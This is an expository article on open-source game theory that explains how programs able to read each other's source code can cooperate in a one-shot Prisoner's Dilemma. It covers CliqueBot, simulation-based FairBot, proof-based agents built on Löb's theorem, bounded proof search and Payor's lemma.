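# Open-source game theory: agents that read each other's source code

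## How can reading each other's programs make cooperation an equilibrium?

Open-source game theory studies players who can read each other's decision procedures before they act. In the standard model, the players are computer programs, and each receives the other's source code as input. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They had in mind both software agents, whose code other software can inspect, and human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. The field began with a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of two parties who each do what is individually best and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

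### The dilemma and the open-source game

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. So a player who cares only about her own payoff defects. Two such players therefore get 1 each, but they would get 2 each if both cooperated. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies such that no player would gain by changing hers alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

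Each player would like to say "I will cooperate if you will", but the original game has no such move. The open-source game makes it possible by having each player, now called a designer, submit a program. Each program reads its own text and the other program's, then outputs an action in the original game. The designers receive the payoffs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a choice of programs such that no designer would gain by changing only her own program. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game the designers play. In his example, two programmers decide whether to open some of their private disk space to public use. Each benefits from the other's space but would rather keep her own private.

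### CliqueBot

Tennenholtz drew on von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. He used this idea to build a program now called CliqueBot, which compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two match exactly, and defects otherwise.

Suppose both designers submit CliqueBot. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each designer earns 2. If one designer submits a different program instead, the texts differ, so the other designer's CliqueBot defects and she can earn at most 1. She can't keep CliqueBot's text and still defect, because the text determines the behaviour. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and its payoffs are unchanged. The usual argument for defecting holds the opponent's action fixed while a player varies her own.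 It fails here because the opponent's action depends on the program she submits.

The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. R. P. McAfee described games between programs in 1984, and in 1988 J. V. Howard wrote a program in BASIC that printed "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" otherwise. Several authors seem to have thought of CliqueBot independently.

This approach requires an exact match. Two programs that otherwise behave identically will defect on each other if they differ by a space or a comment, or if one is translated into another programming language. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist responsible for much of the later work, gave an example in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). If one designer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different,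 defect, else cooperate", both programs defect. Designers who can talk beforehand can agree on a text. Those who work separately, perhaps years apart, on programs that do more than play one tiny game are unlikely to produce the same file. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) compared a population of such agents to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer can reduce the problem by giving her program a list of approved partners, but then somebody has to foresee every partner worth having.

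### The folk theorems, and too many equilibria

Tennenholtz extended this method from the Prisoner's Dilemma to other games. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. Tennenholtz proved that if players can reach a combination of payoffs by choosing their strategies independently, and each gets at least her minimax value, then some program equilibrium gives those payoffs. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that circulated long before anyone claimed credit for it.

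The proof uses a more elaborate CliqueBot. Every player submits a program text that lists the strategy each player is supposed to follow and, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold her to her minimax value. If all the texts match, each program plays its assigned strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs play the strategies that punish her. Because the programs read the deviation before they act, they can punish it even in a one-shot game, whereas punishment in a repeated game has to wait until the next round.

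Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a stronger result for two players in a more general setting. They replaced programs with commitment devices, which include contracts, lawyers and newspaper advertisements that promise to match a competitor's price. Each device selects its owner's action based on the opponent's device. The devices are deterministic and the players randomise when choosing among them, whereas in Tennenholtz's model each designer picks one program, which may randomise when it runs.

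This enlarges what the players can achieve. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2; if only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing; if both give way, neither gets anything. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gives way would give each an average of 5. Players who randomise independently cannot match this, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. If each fights with probability f, each expects 10f − 8f², which is at most 3⅛. Kalai and colleagues get the full 5 by having each player put a random number between 0 and 1 into her device. The devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the fraction left to decide who gives way. As long as one player draws her number evenly from the whole range, the result is evenly spread too, so the other player cannot bias it.

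Commitment in their model is also voluntary. For every action, a player has a neutral device that just plays that action, and opposing devices cannot react to which one she chose. She can always play the original game as if nobody had offered her a commitment. Tennenholtz's players cannot opt out this way, because an opponent's program can read even a program that always defects.

However, these theorems allow too many equilibria to predict what the players will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, just as two CliqueBots are. Unequal outcomes can be equilibria too. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player earns 1.2 and her partner earns 2.4.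 She can't gain by switching, because her partner's program defects against any other program text, which would leave her with at most 1.

Both players can do badly if they fail to settle on the same equilibrium. If each designer submits the program for the bargain that favours her, each program finds that the other's text doesn't match and punishes, so both earn 1 even though both wanted some form of cooperation. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect people who can talk first to coordinate fairly well, even when the talk isn't binding. Cooperation through source code therefore still depends on a convention, and equilibrium theory alone does not explain where that convention comes from.

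### Looking at behaviour instead of text

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so CliqueBot's fragility can't be fixed by making it cooperate with every program that behaves the same way. Designers need a weaker condition. They also need to deal with programs that never finish, a problem Tennenholtz avoided by allowing only programs without loops.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, let designers submit any program but discounted their payoffs for running time. If a program takes t steps, its designer's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is just below 1 (he suggests about one minus a trillionth). A designer whose program never halts gets nothing. His equilibrium programs still compare texts, but when the texts differ, they run the opponent's program to find its action and then choose the reply that hurts the opponent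 most. This punishment is harsher than Tennenholtz's, which the punisher has to choose without knowing the deviator's action. Fortnow's folk theorem covers the coordinated randomising that Kalai and colleagues allow, but only to within a small margin, because even programs that don't deviate take a few steps. It also requires each player's equilibrium payoff to exceed her punishment payoff; otherwise she would rather act at once and save the computing time.

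van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, dropped the comparison of texts altogether. In their model a program can attach conditions to its actions that refer directly to what the other player does, and the programs check these conditions by model checking, a standard technique for verifying software. They call an outcome coherent if every action in it satisfies the condition its program attached to it. Rewording a program without changing its meaning makes no difference, which is what one wanted. But let both programs be "I cooperate if and only if he does", and two outcomes are coherent, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Change one program to "I cooperate if and only if he defects" and there is no coherent outcome left. The conditions are clear enough taken singly; together they may fail to settle what happens. Programs that search for proofs about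 each other face the same circle, and there a theorem of logic breaks it.

### Simulation, and how to make it stop

A designer who prefers to avoid logic could have her program run the opponent's program, with her program's source code as input, and copy the resulting action. This works against many opponents, but against a copy of itself the program never halts, because each copy runs the other in an endless chain of simulations and none ever chooses an action.

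Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple fix, a program called the epsilon-grounded FairBot. With some small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the opponent's previous move. For the epsilon-grounded FairBot, the earlier rounds all take place inside the simulation.

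When two copies of the program play each other, the first either cooperates immediately, with probability ε, or simulates the second, which follows the same rule and may simulate the first in turn. This chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the result of the one it simulated, so the two copies always cooperate, however small ε is. With ε at 0.01, chains average 100 runs, and fewer than one in a hundred exceeds 500.

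To see that this is an equilibrium, consider an opponent that cooperates with probability p against the epsilon-grounded FairBot. The opponent's program behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game, because it receives the same input in both and has no way to tell them apart. The FairBot therefore cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p. Cooperating costs the opponent 1, and the FairBot's cooperation is worth 2 to it, so its expected payoff is

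1 − p + 2q = 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε).

When ε is below ½, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, so its best reply is to always cooperate and earn 2, as another copy of the program does. Extra spaces and reordered code no longer matter, because the program responds only to what its opponent does.

Against a constant defector, the epsilon-grounded FairBot still cooperates with probability ε, so it earns 1 − ε on average while the defector earns 1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.01, these payoffs are 0.99 and 1.02. Lowering ε shrinks FairBot's loss but makes the chains of simulation longer.

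The program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Filan found this sad. Oesterheld was less sure that it is a mistake, because the opponent's designer might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a second program that checks how others treat the unconditional cooperator. The second program could then punish any program that exploits the first. I think this argument is strong when a strategist designed the opponent, but very weak when the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, which is Oesterheld's own example.

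### What simulation can and cannot reach

Oesterheld's program was built for two players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) studied how much of Tennenholtz's folk theorem can be recovered through simulation, and for how many players.

With three players, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. A program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, and each of those does the same, so for any ε below ½ the expected number grows with each level. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of ever halting is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 0.01. Simulating one opponent picked at random keeps the process finite. This is enough in some games, but it fails when a punisher has to know who defected first, because a simulated player may be defecting only to punish someone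 else.

Their solution fixes the depth of simulation in advance. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers, and its time step is the number that come before the first one below ε. It then simulates the other programs on the same sequence with the beginning cut off, which places every simulated program at an earlier step. A program at the earliest step acts without simulating anyone, so every chain of simulations ends. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can also keep the expected running time finite.

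The payoffs the players can then reach depend on whether their programs share a source of random numbers. If they do, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players: every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than her minimax value can be reached in a program equilibrium, including payoffs that require coordinated randomising. If each program has only private random numbers, some of those payoffs can no longer be reached in equilibrium.

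Their example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. The others can stop her only if both hire lawyers, which gives everyone 9. One pirate can write a program that defects with probability ¾ and that each of the others catches defecting in simulation at most ¾ of the time. With private random numbers, they catch her independently of each other and of whether she really defects. Both therefore hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and she averages 10¾, more than she would get by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, she still averages a little over 10.6. With shared random numbers, the two can punish together, and full cooperation is an equilibrium again.

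Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that use their opponents' code only by running it can sustain full cooperation in the pirates' game, given a mild condition that rules out refusing to halt as a punishment. But private randomness is enough to sustain any independently reachable payoffs above the minimax values in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

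### Who is choosing

In all these equilibria, the players are the designers, who choose which programs to submit. A designer's choice between CliqueBot and a program that always defects affects what the other program does, because the other program reads her submission. Ordinary game theory fully covers this. CliqueBot itself only compares two files and follows an instruction, without weighing any options.

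Philosophers writing about copies have mostly asked whether an agent facing an exact copy of itself ought to cooperate. They discuss this in the literature on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act on the fact that one's choice is evidence of what a predictor has already done. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles that problem. Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent should choose as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. On these views, a running agent should cooperate with its source-code twin, even though its action has no causal influence on the twin's. Causal decision theorists disagree because the agent can't change what its twin does, and defecting gives a payoff 1 higher either way. A designer who expects to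 meet CliqueBot has the same reason to submit it whichever view she holds.

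## How can two agents that each wait for proof of the other's cooperation both cooperate?

A program can try to prove what its opponent will do from the opponent's source code, instead of running it. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check one. A program that can check proofs can also search for them, for instance by trying every string in turn. The usual axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the natural numbers. It can also express statements about programs, because logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers.

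FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It is an idealised agent that can consider proofs of any length. If everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

FairBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, but this is harder to see. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. The proof would seemingly have to show that the first copy proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain all that, which suggests that both searches will fail and both copies will defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, using a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. After about five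 minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% expected defection. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including Critch, got it wrong at first. Some people did predict cooperation because it would be better for both programs, but FairBot's code doesn't take payoffs into account.

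In fact both copies cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □p means "p has a proof". In 1955 the logician M. H. Löb showed that if a system such as Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p ("if p has a proof, then p is true"), then it proves p. This is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to prove □p → p for every p, including false ones.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose the system proves □p → p, and add "p is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that the original system has no proof of p. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because any contradiction derived from "p is false" would give the original system a proof of p. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so the original system proves p.

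Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If p has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □p → p is true, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic also proves p, and each copy finds the proof. The axioms therefore rule out the outcome that the regress argument treats as a safe default, in which both searches fail. There is no matching argument for defection, because FairBot doesn't act on proofs of defection.

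The two programs need not be identical. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev and extend it to two different versions of FairBot. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". The two programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The versions can be in different programming languages and can even use incompatible axioms. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent still cooperates with one that assumes it is consistent, since both can prove everything that Peano Arithmetic proves.

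### PrudentBot and the modal agents

Like the epsilon-grounded version, FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. In their example, someone with a cold decides whether to go out and infect friends. This can be modeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, because it has not mutated into something that would put its host in hospital. Nobody thinks the patient is therefore obliged to spread it.

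An alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against an agent that always defects. An agent that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

PrudentBot runs its second search in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector. FairBot defects because no proof of the defector's cooperation exists, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Without the axiom, PrudentBot also could not cooperate with its own copies.

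FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, meaning that each one's action depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent treats it and certain simpler agents. Rewriting an opponent's code doesn't change a modal agent's action if the two versions provably behave alike, so CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues can compute the outcome between any two modal agents from the logical formulas that define them, and two of them wrote a program that does so. They also prove that PrudentBot's check on a third party is necessary, because a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it must treat FairBot and an unconditional cooperator alike if both provably cooperate with it.

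No modal agent is best against every opponent. For any two that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector, so it defects against PrudentBot, which does not. Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice. The case for PrudentBot thus depends on which opponents it is likely to meet.

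Nobody can build these agents as defined, because an unlimited search never ends when no proof exists. A real FairBot facing a defector would search forever instead of defecting. Barasz and colleagues treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic, and expected versions with limited searches to behave the same way, given a bounded form of Löb's theorem.

### The bounded Löb theorem

DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs of up to k characters. If it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The limit k, its proof budget, is in characters rather than lines because a line can be arbitrarily long.

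If the proof budget is tiny, no proof of cooperation fits within it, and two copies of DUPOC both defect. If the budget is large, Löb's original theorem doesn't apply, because DUPOC's code guarantees cooperation only if there is a *short* proof. Critch proved the version needed for bounded proofs in a 2016 preprint, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch 2019).

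Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and f(k) a computable limit on proof length. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, if f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to verify another proof. When a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists in at most e(n) characters. The theorem requires f(k) to outgrow e(c log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log₂ k binary digits. Critch expected e(n) to be roughly proportional to n, because checking a line of a proof mostly means comparing strings. In that case, f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

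The proof starts by choosing a length g(k) that outgrows log k but is small enough for f(k) to outgrow e(g(k)). It then constructs a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself:

*If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k).*

The diagonal lemma, a standard tool of logic, shows that such sentences exist, and Critch extended it so that one formula covers every k. The argument then has four steps.

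1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. By checking that proof, the system can prove that it exists, in at most e(g(k)) characters. But ψ(k) states that p(k) follows from the existence of such a proof. Put together, these give a proof of p(k) whose length is about g(k) + e(g(k)), plus a multiple of log k. For large k this is less than f(k).
2. By the theorem's assumption, a proof of p(k) that short makes p(k) true. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself, which the system has now proved for all large k.
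3. That proof treats k as a variable, so its length is fixed. To get ψ(k) for a particular k, one adds a final line with the number written in, which costs about log k more characters. A billion has 30 binary digits, only ten more than a million. For large k the total is below g(k), so ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters.
4. By step 2, p(k) follows.

For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) = k. DUPOC's code makes the assumption true, so the two copies cooperate when k is above some threshold. The proof they find doesn't contain an endless series of proofs about proofs, because ψ(k) refers to itself directly.

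Two such copies also form a program equilibrium. If one designer submits a different program, the remaining DUPOC cooperates only if the new program provably cooperates too, so that designer gets at most 2, the payoff she already had.

### Programs that differ

Critch generalised the result to pairs of programs that need to share only one property, which he calls G-fairness. A program is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its budget, that its opponent cooperates with it. The budget is k plus an allowance G that grows with the length of the opponent's code, since proofs about longer programs tend to be longer. For any two G-fair programs, there is a threshold such that they cooperate whenever both values of k exceed it.

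The allowance has to be large enough, and if the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, a little over six times the square of the opponent's length is sufficient. For an opponent 1,000 characters long, that is about six million extra characters. The proof that the two agents cooperate applies the bounded Löb theorem to the statement "these two programs cooperate whenever both their budgets exceed k".

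A G-fair program must cooperate when its opponent provably cooperates with it, but its behaviour is otherwise unrestricted, so a program that always cooperates is also G-fair. Designers of G-fair programs do not have to agree on the exact source code, whereas designers using CliqueBot do. However, their proof systems must meet the theorem's conditions, and their code must be clear enough to keep proofs about it short.

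### Is the threshold a real number?

Shortly after the preprint appeared, Stevens (2016) objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that the result might not apply to programs anyone could run. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers larger than every ordinary one, and the axioms cannot rule these numbers out. If the threshold were a non-standard number, two real DUPOCs would never reach it, however large their budgets.

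Critch's theorem establishes, from outside the system, that there is an ordinary number, and that the system proves p(k) for every k above this threshold. Stevens's objection would succeed if the system proved only that some threshold exists. His argument goes wrong when he moves the whole theorem, including the claim that the threshold exists, inside a non-standard structure. The threshold comes from comparing how fast particular functions grow. For an unusual f, one would have to check that the system can prove the comparison, but for DUPOC, where f(k) = k, this is elementary arithmetic.

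In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the matter for a concrete system, Peano Arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions. They proved the bounded theorem and DUPOC's cooperation with itself in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. Their threshold is explicitly an ordinary natural number, and for any k above it, the required proof exists and fits within k symbols.

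They also replaced Critch's assumption about the length of these checks with a proof. In their system, a proof that another proof exists has a length at most polynomial, of degree 16, in the length of the other proof. Establishing this took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. A polynomial bound is enough because the argument only checks proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k is smaller than k when k is large enough.

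However, "eventually" can mean a very large k. Even with all constants set to 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ exceeds k for every k from 3 to about 3 × 10³². The actual requirement may be much lower than the proved bound, so this doesn't show that DUPOC needs such a large budget. But Duclaux and colleagues do not compute the threshold, so their theorem gives a designer no value of k to use.

### The cost of searching

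The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. The sample code by Critch and colleagues uses 100 different characters, so there are 10²⁰⁰ possible strings of length 100. Oesterheld considers this growth an argument for simulation, which his epsilon-grounded FairBot uses.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the proof of their own mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The details of that proof vary with the code, so they expect real systems to need the search heuristics of existing proof software. They conjectured that, with these heuristics, two DUPOCs could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer.

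This answers the objection only when a proof exists and the designers know roughly what it looks like. No proof of cooperation exists against a defector, so DUPOC has to exhaust its search budget before it defects. A designer could stop the search early, but only by making sure that the proofs needed for cooperation come before the cut-off. Duclaux and colleagues consider completing the search impractical, and prove what their programs do instead of running them. In return for the extra computation, DUPOC gives a constant defector nothing, whereas the epsilon-grounded FairBot gives up a little every time.

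### Payor's lemma

A shorter argument for cooperation avoids Löb's theorem. James Payor found that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) explains this by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates whenever it can verify that it will.

| Line | Why it holds | Meaning for the group |
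|---|---|---|
| 1. x → (□x → x) | Logical truth | Cooperating makes it trustworthy |
| 2. □x → □(□x → x) | From 1 | If it can verify cooperation, it can verify trustworthiness |
| 3. □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | It cooperates if it can verify trustworthiness |
| 4. □x → x | From 2 and 3 | It is trustworthy |
| 5. □(□x → x) | From 4, which now has a proof | It can verify that it is trustworthy |
| 6. x | From 3 and 5 | It cooperates |

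In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system. Each agent cooperates if it can prove the statement "if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates." Together these rules give line 3, so all three cooperate. Critch estimates that using the lemma shortens the proof from about 18 lines to about 6. The 18 lines include proving Löb's theorem from scratch, so the saving is smaller for a system that already has the theorem.

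Payor's lemma also assumes less than Löb's theorem, since it needs neither a self-referring sentence nor the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that it therefore holds in even the weakest of the standard modal logics. This may help agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that the pattern of Löb's theorem breaks down under uncertainty, because one can be confident that one's belief about x is accurate and still think x unlikely. The post does not yet offer a decision procedure based on Payor's lemma as a replacement.

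Limiting the length of searches creates a problem, because "If there is a short proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates" is true whenever no such proof exists. An agent with a much longer search could prove that there is none, which would prove the statement, and then cooperate with a defector. In the discussion of his post, Critch sketches a bounded version of the lemma but says he has not worked out the lengths precisely. Another participant suggests a rule for two agents. Each searches up to i characters for a proof that if its own cooperation has a proof slightly longer than i, the other agent cooperates, and it cooperates if it finds one. A successful search would itself supply that slightly longer proof, so the if-then statement could not be true merely because no such proof existed.

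## Which proof-seeking designs cooperate, and what follows for institutions?

CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DUPOC's default and looks more lenient. It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent defects against it. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise it cooperates. Because it defects only after proving that its opponent does, it never defects against a cooperator. DUPOC's corresponding guarantee is that it never cooperates with a defector. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with a program that always defects, since ten characters are too few to prove that the program defects. With a budget of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

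One would expect two CUPODs to get on well. Critch and colleagues proved that for large k they defect against each other.

### Why two CUPODs defect

The regress argument that misled people about DUPOC also fails for two copies of CUPOD, where it suggests that both searches will run out and both programs will cooperate. To see why, let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)".

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. CUPOD(k) checks every string of that length, so it finds the proof and defects, which makes p(k) true.
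2. Step 1 relies only on CUPOD's code and works for every k, so the proof system can prove it for all k at once.
3. That is what the bounded Löb theorem assumes, so the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.
4. For large k this proof fits within the budget, so both copies find it and defect.

The same argument applies to DUPOC, with cooperation and defection swapped. The outcome depends less on a program's default action than on which proof it acts on.

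### Programs that look for conditionals

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") only has to prove the weaker statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". CIMCIC still cannot be exploited, because whenever it cooperates, it has proved that statement, so its opponent cooperates too.

Two CIMCICs cooperate when k is large, even though each makes its cooperation conditional on the other's. A short proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into a proof of the conditional that each program looks for, and both then cooperate. The statement "both cooperate" therefore meets the condition of the bounded Löb theorem, which implies that it is true for large k. The same argument works for CIMCIC against DUPOC.

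DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") was meant to prevent exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against itself and against CUPOD. The answer to one of their exercises, Example 5.3(a), is that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against any given program once k is large enough. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if DIMCID defects, its conditional is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore yields a proof of the conditional, and DIMCID defects when it finds one. Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID defects, with no assumption about the opponent's behaviour.

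CIMCIC's conditional is also true whenever CIMCIC defects, but this has the opposite effect. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would give it a proof of its conditional, so it would cooperate, contradicting the first proof.

The table shows the outcomes for large k, with the row program's action first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
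| **CUPOD** | C, D | D, D | unsettled | D, D |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | unsettled | C, C | D, D |
| **DIMCID** | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

To test whether these results depend on the rigidity of logic, Critch and colleagues also defined a probabilistic DUPOC. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least ½, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, because two events that each have probability q must overlap at least that much. If their random numbers are independent, the probability is q². At q = 0.9, the lower bound is 0.8 and the independent case gives 0.81. However, chance enters only at the last step, after each program has read all of the other's code and proved an exact statement about it, so the theorem provides little evidence about agents that are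 unsure what the other's code is.

### Rewarding legible cooperation

Critch and colleagues single out DUPOC as the most promising of these designs. DUPOC cooperates only with opponents that cooperate legibly, meaning that it can verify their cooperation within its proof budget. If an opponent's code is too tangled to verify, DUPOC defects even if the opponent cooperates. When the budgets are large enough, DUPOC also cooperates with every G-fair program, which is any program that cooperates with legible cooperators. It therefore rewards both legible cooperation and programs that reward legible cooperation.

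The second reward is less selective than it sounds, because an unconditional cooperator is also G-fair and DUPOC treats it just as well as a program that checks its opponents. DUPOC defects against illegible cooperators, such as CUPOD, leaving them with the worst payoff in the game.

### Swapping the actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. They recognized that the symmetry between the two programs suggested this outcome. But a proof system needn't treat the symbols for cooperation and defection alike, so swapping them in a statement might change the length of its shortest proof.

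Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. It has one symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, but the axiom does not fix which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. So a proof search for a statement succeeds exactly when a search with the same budget succeeds for the statement with the symbols swapped.

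Sentences also have to name programs. If DUPOC's name were just a number, exchanging the action symbols would not change it, and the new sentence would still be about DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give a program and its mirror image the same number, followed by the two action symbols, whose order tells the programs apart. Exchanging the symbols then turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

Suppose DUPOC plays *a* against CUPOD, and CUPOD plays *b*. If we swap cooperation and defection in both programs, DUPOC becomes CUPOD, CUPOD becomes DUPOC, and each plays the opposite of its original action. The new CUPOD therefore plays the opposite of *a*. But CUPOD plays *b* against DUPOC, so *b* is the opposite of *a*, and exactly one program cooperates. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k.

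When CUPOD plays DUPOC, CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects, and DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Both statements are true, but neither program finds its proof. Each program makes its move only because its own search failed, and the other program can't prove that failure within k characters.

### Proving that a search has failed

The difficulty in the remaining hard cases is determining the length of the shortest proof that a search of up to k characters has failed.

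The shortest proof of a true statement about a program can be longer than k, the program's limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. So it finds none and defects. The statement that it defects against its copy is then true but has no proof within the limit.

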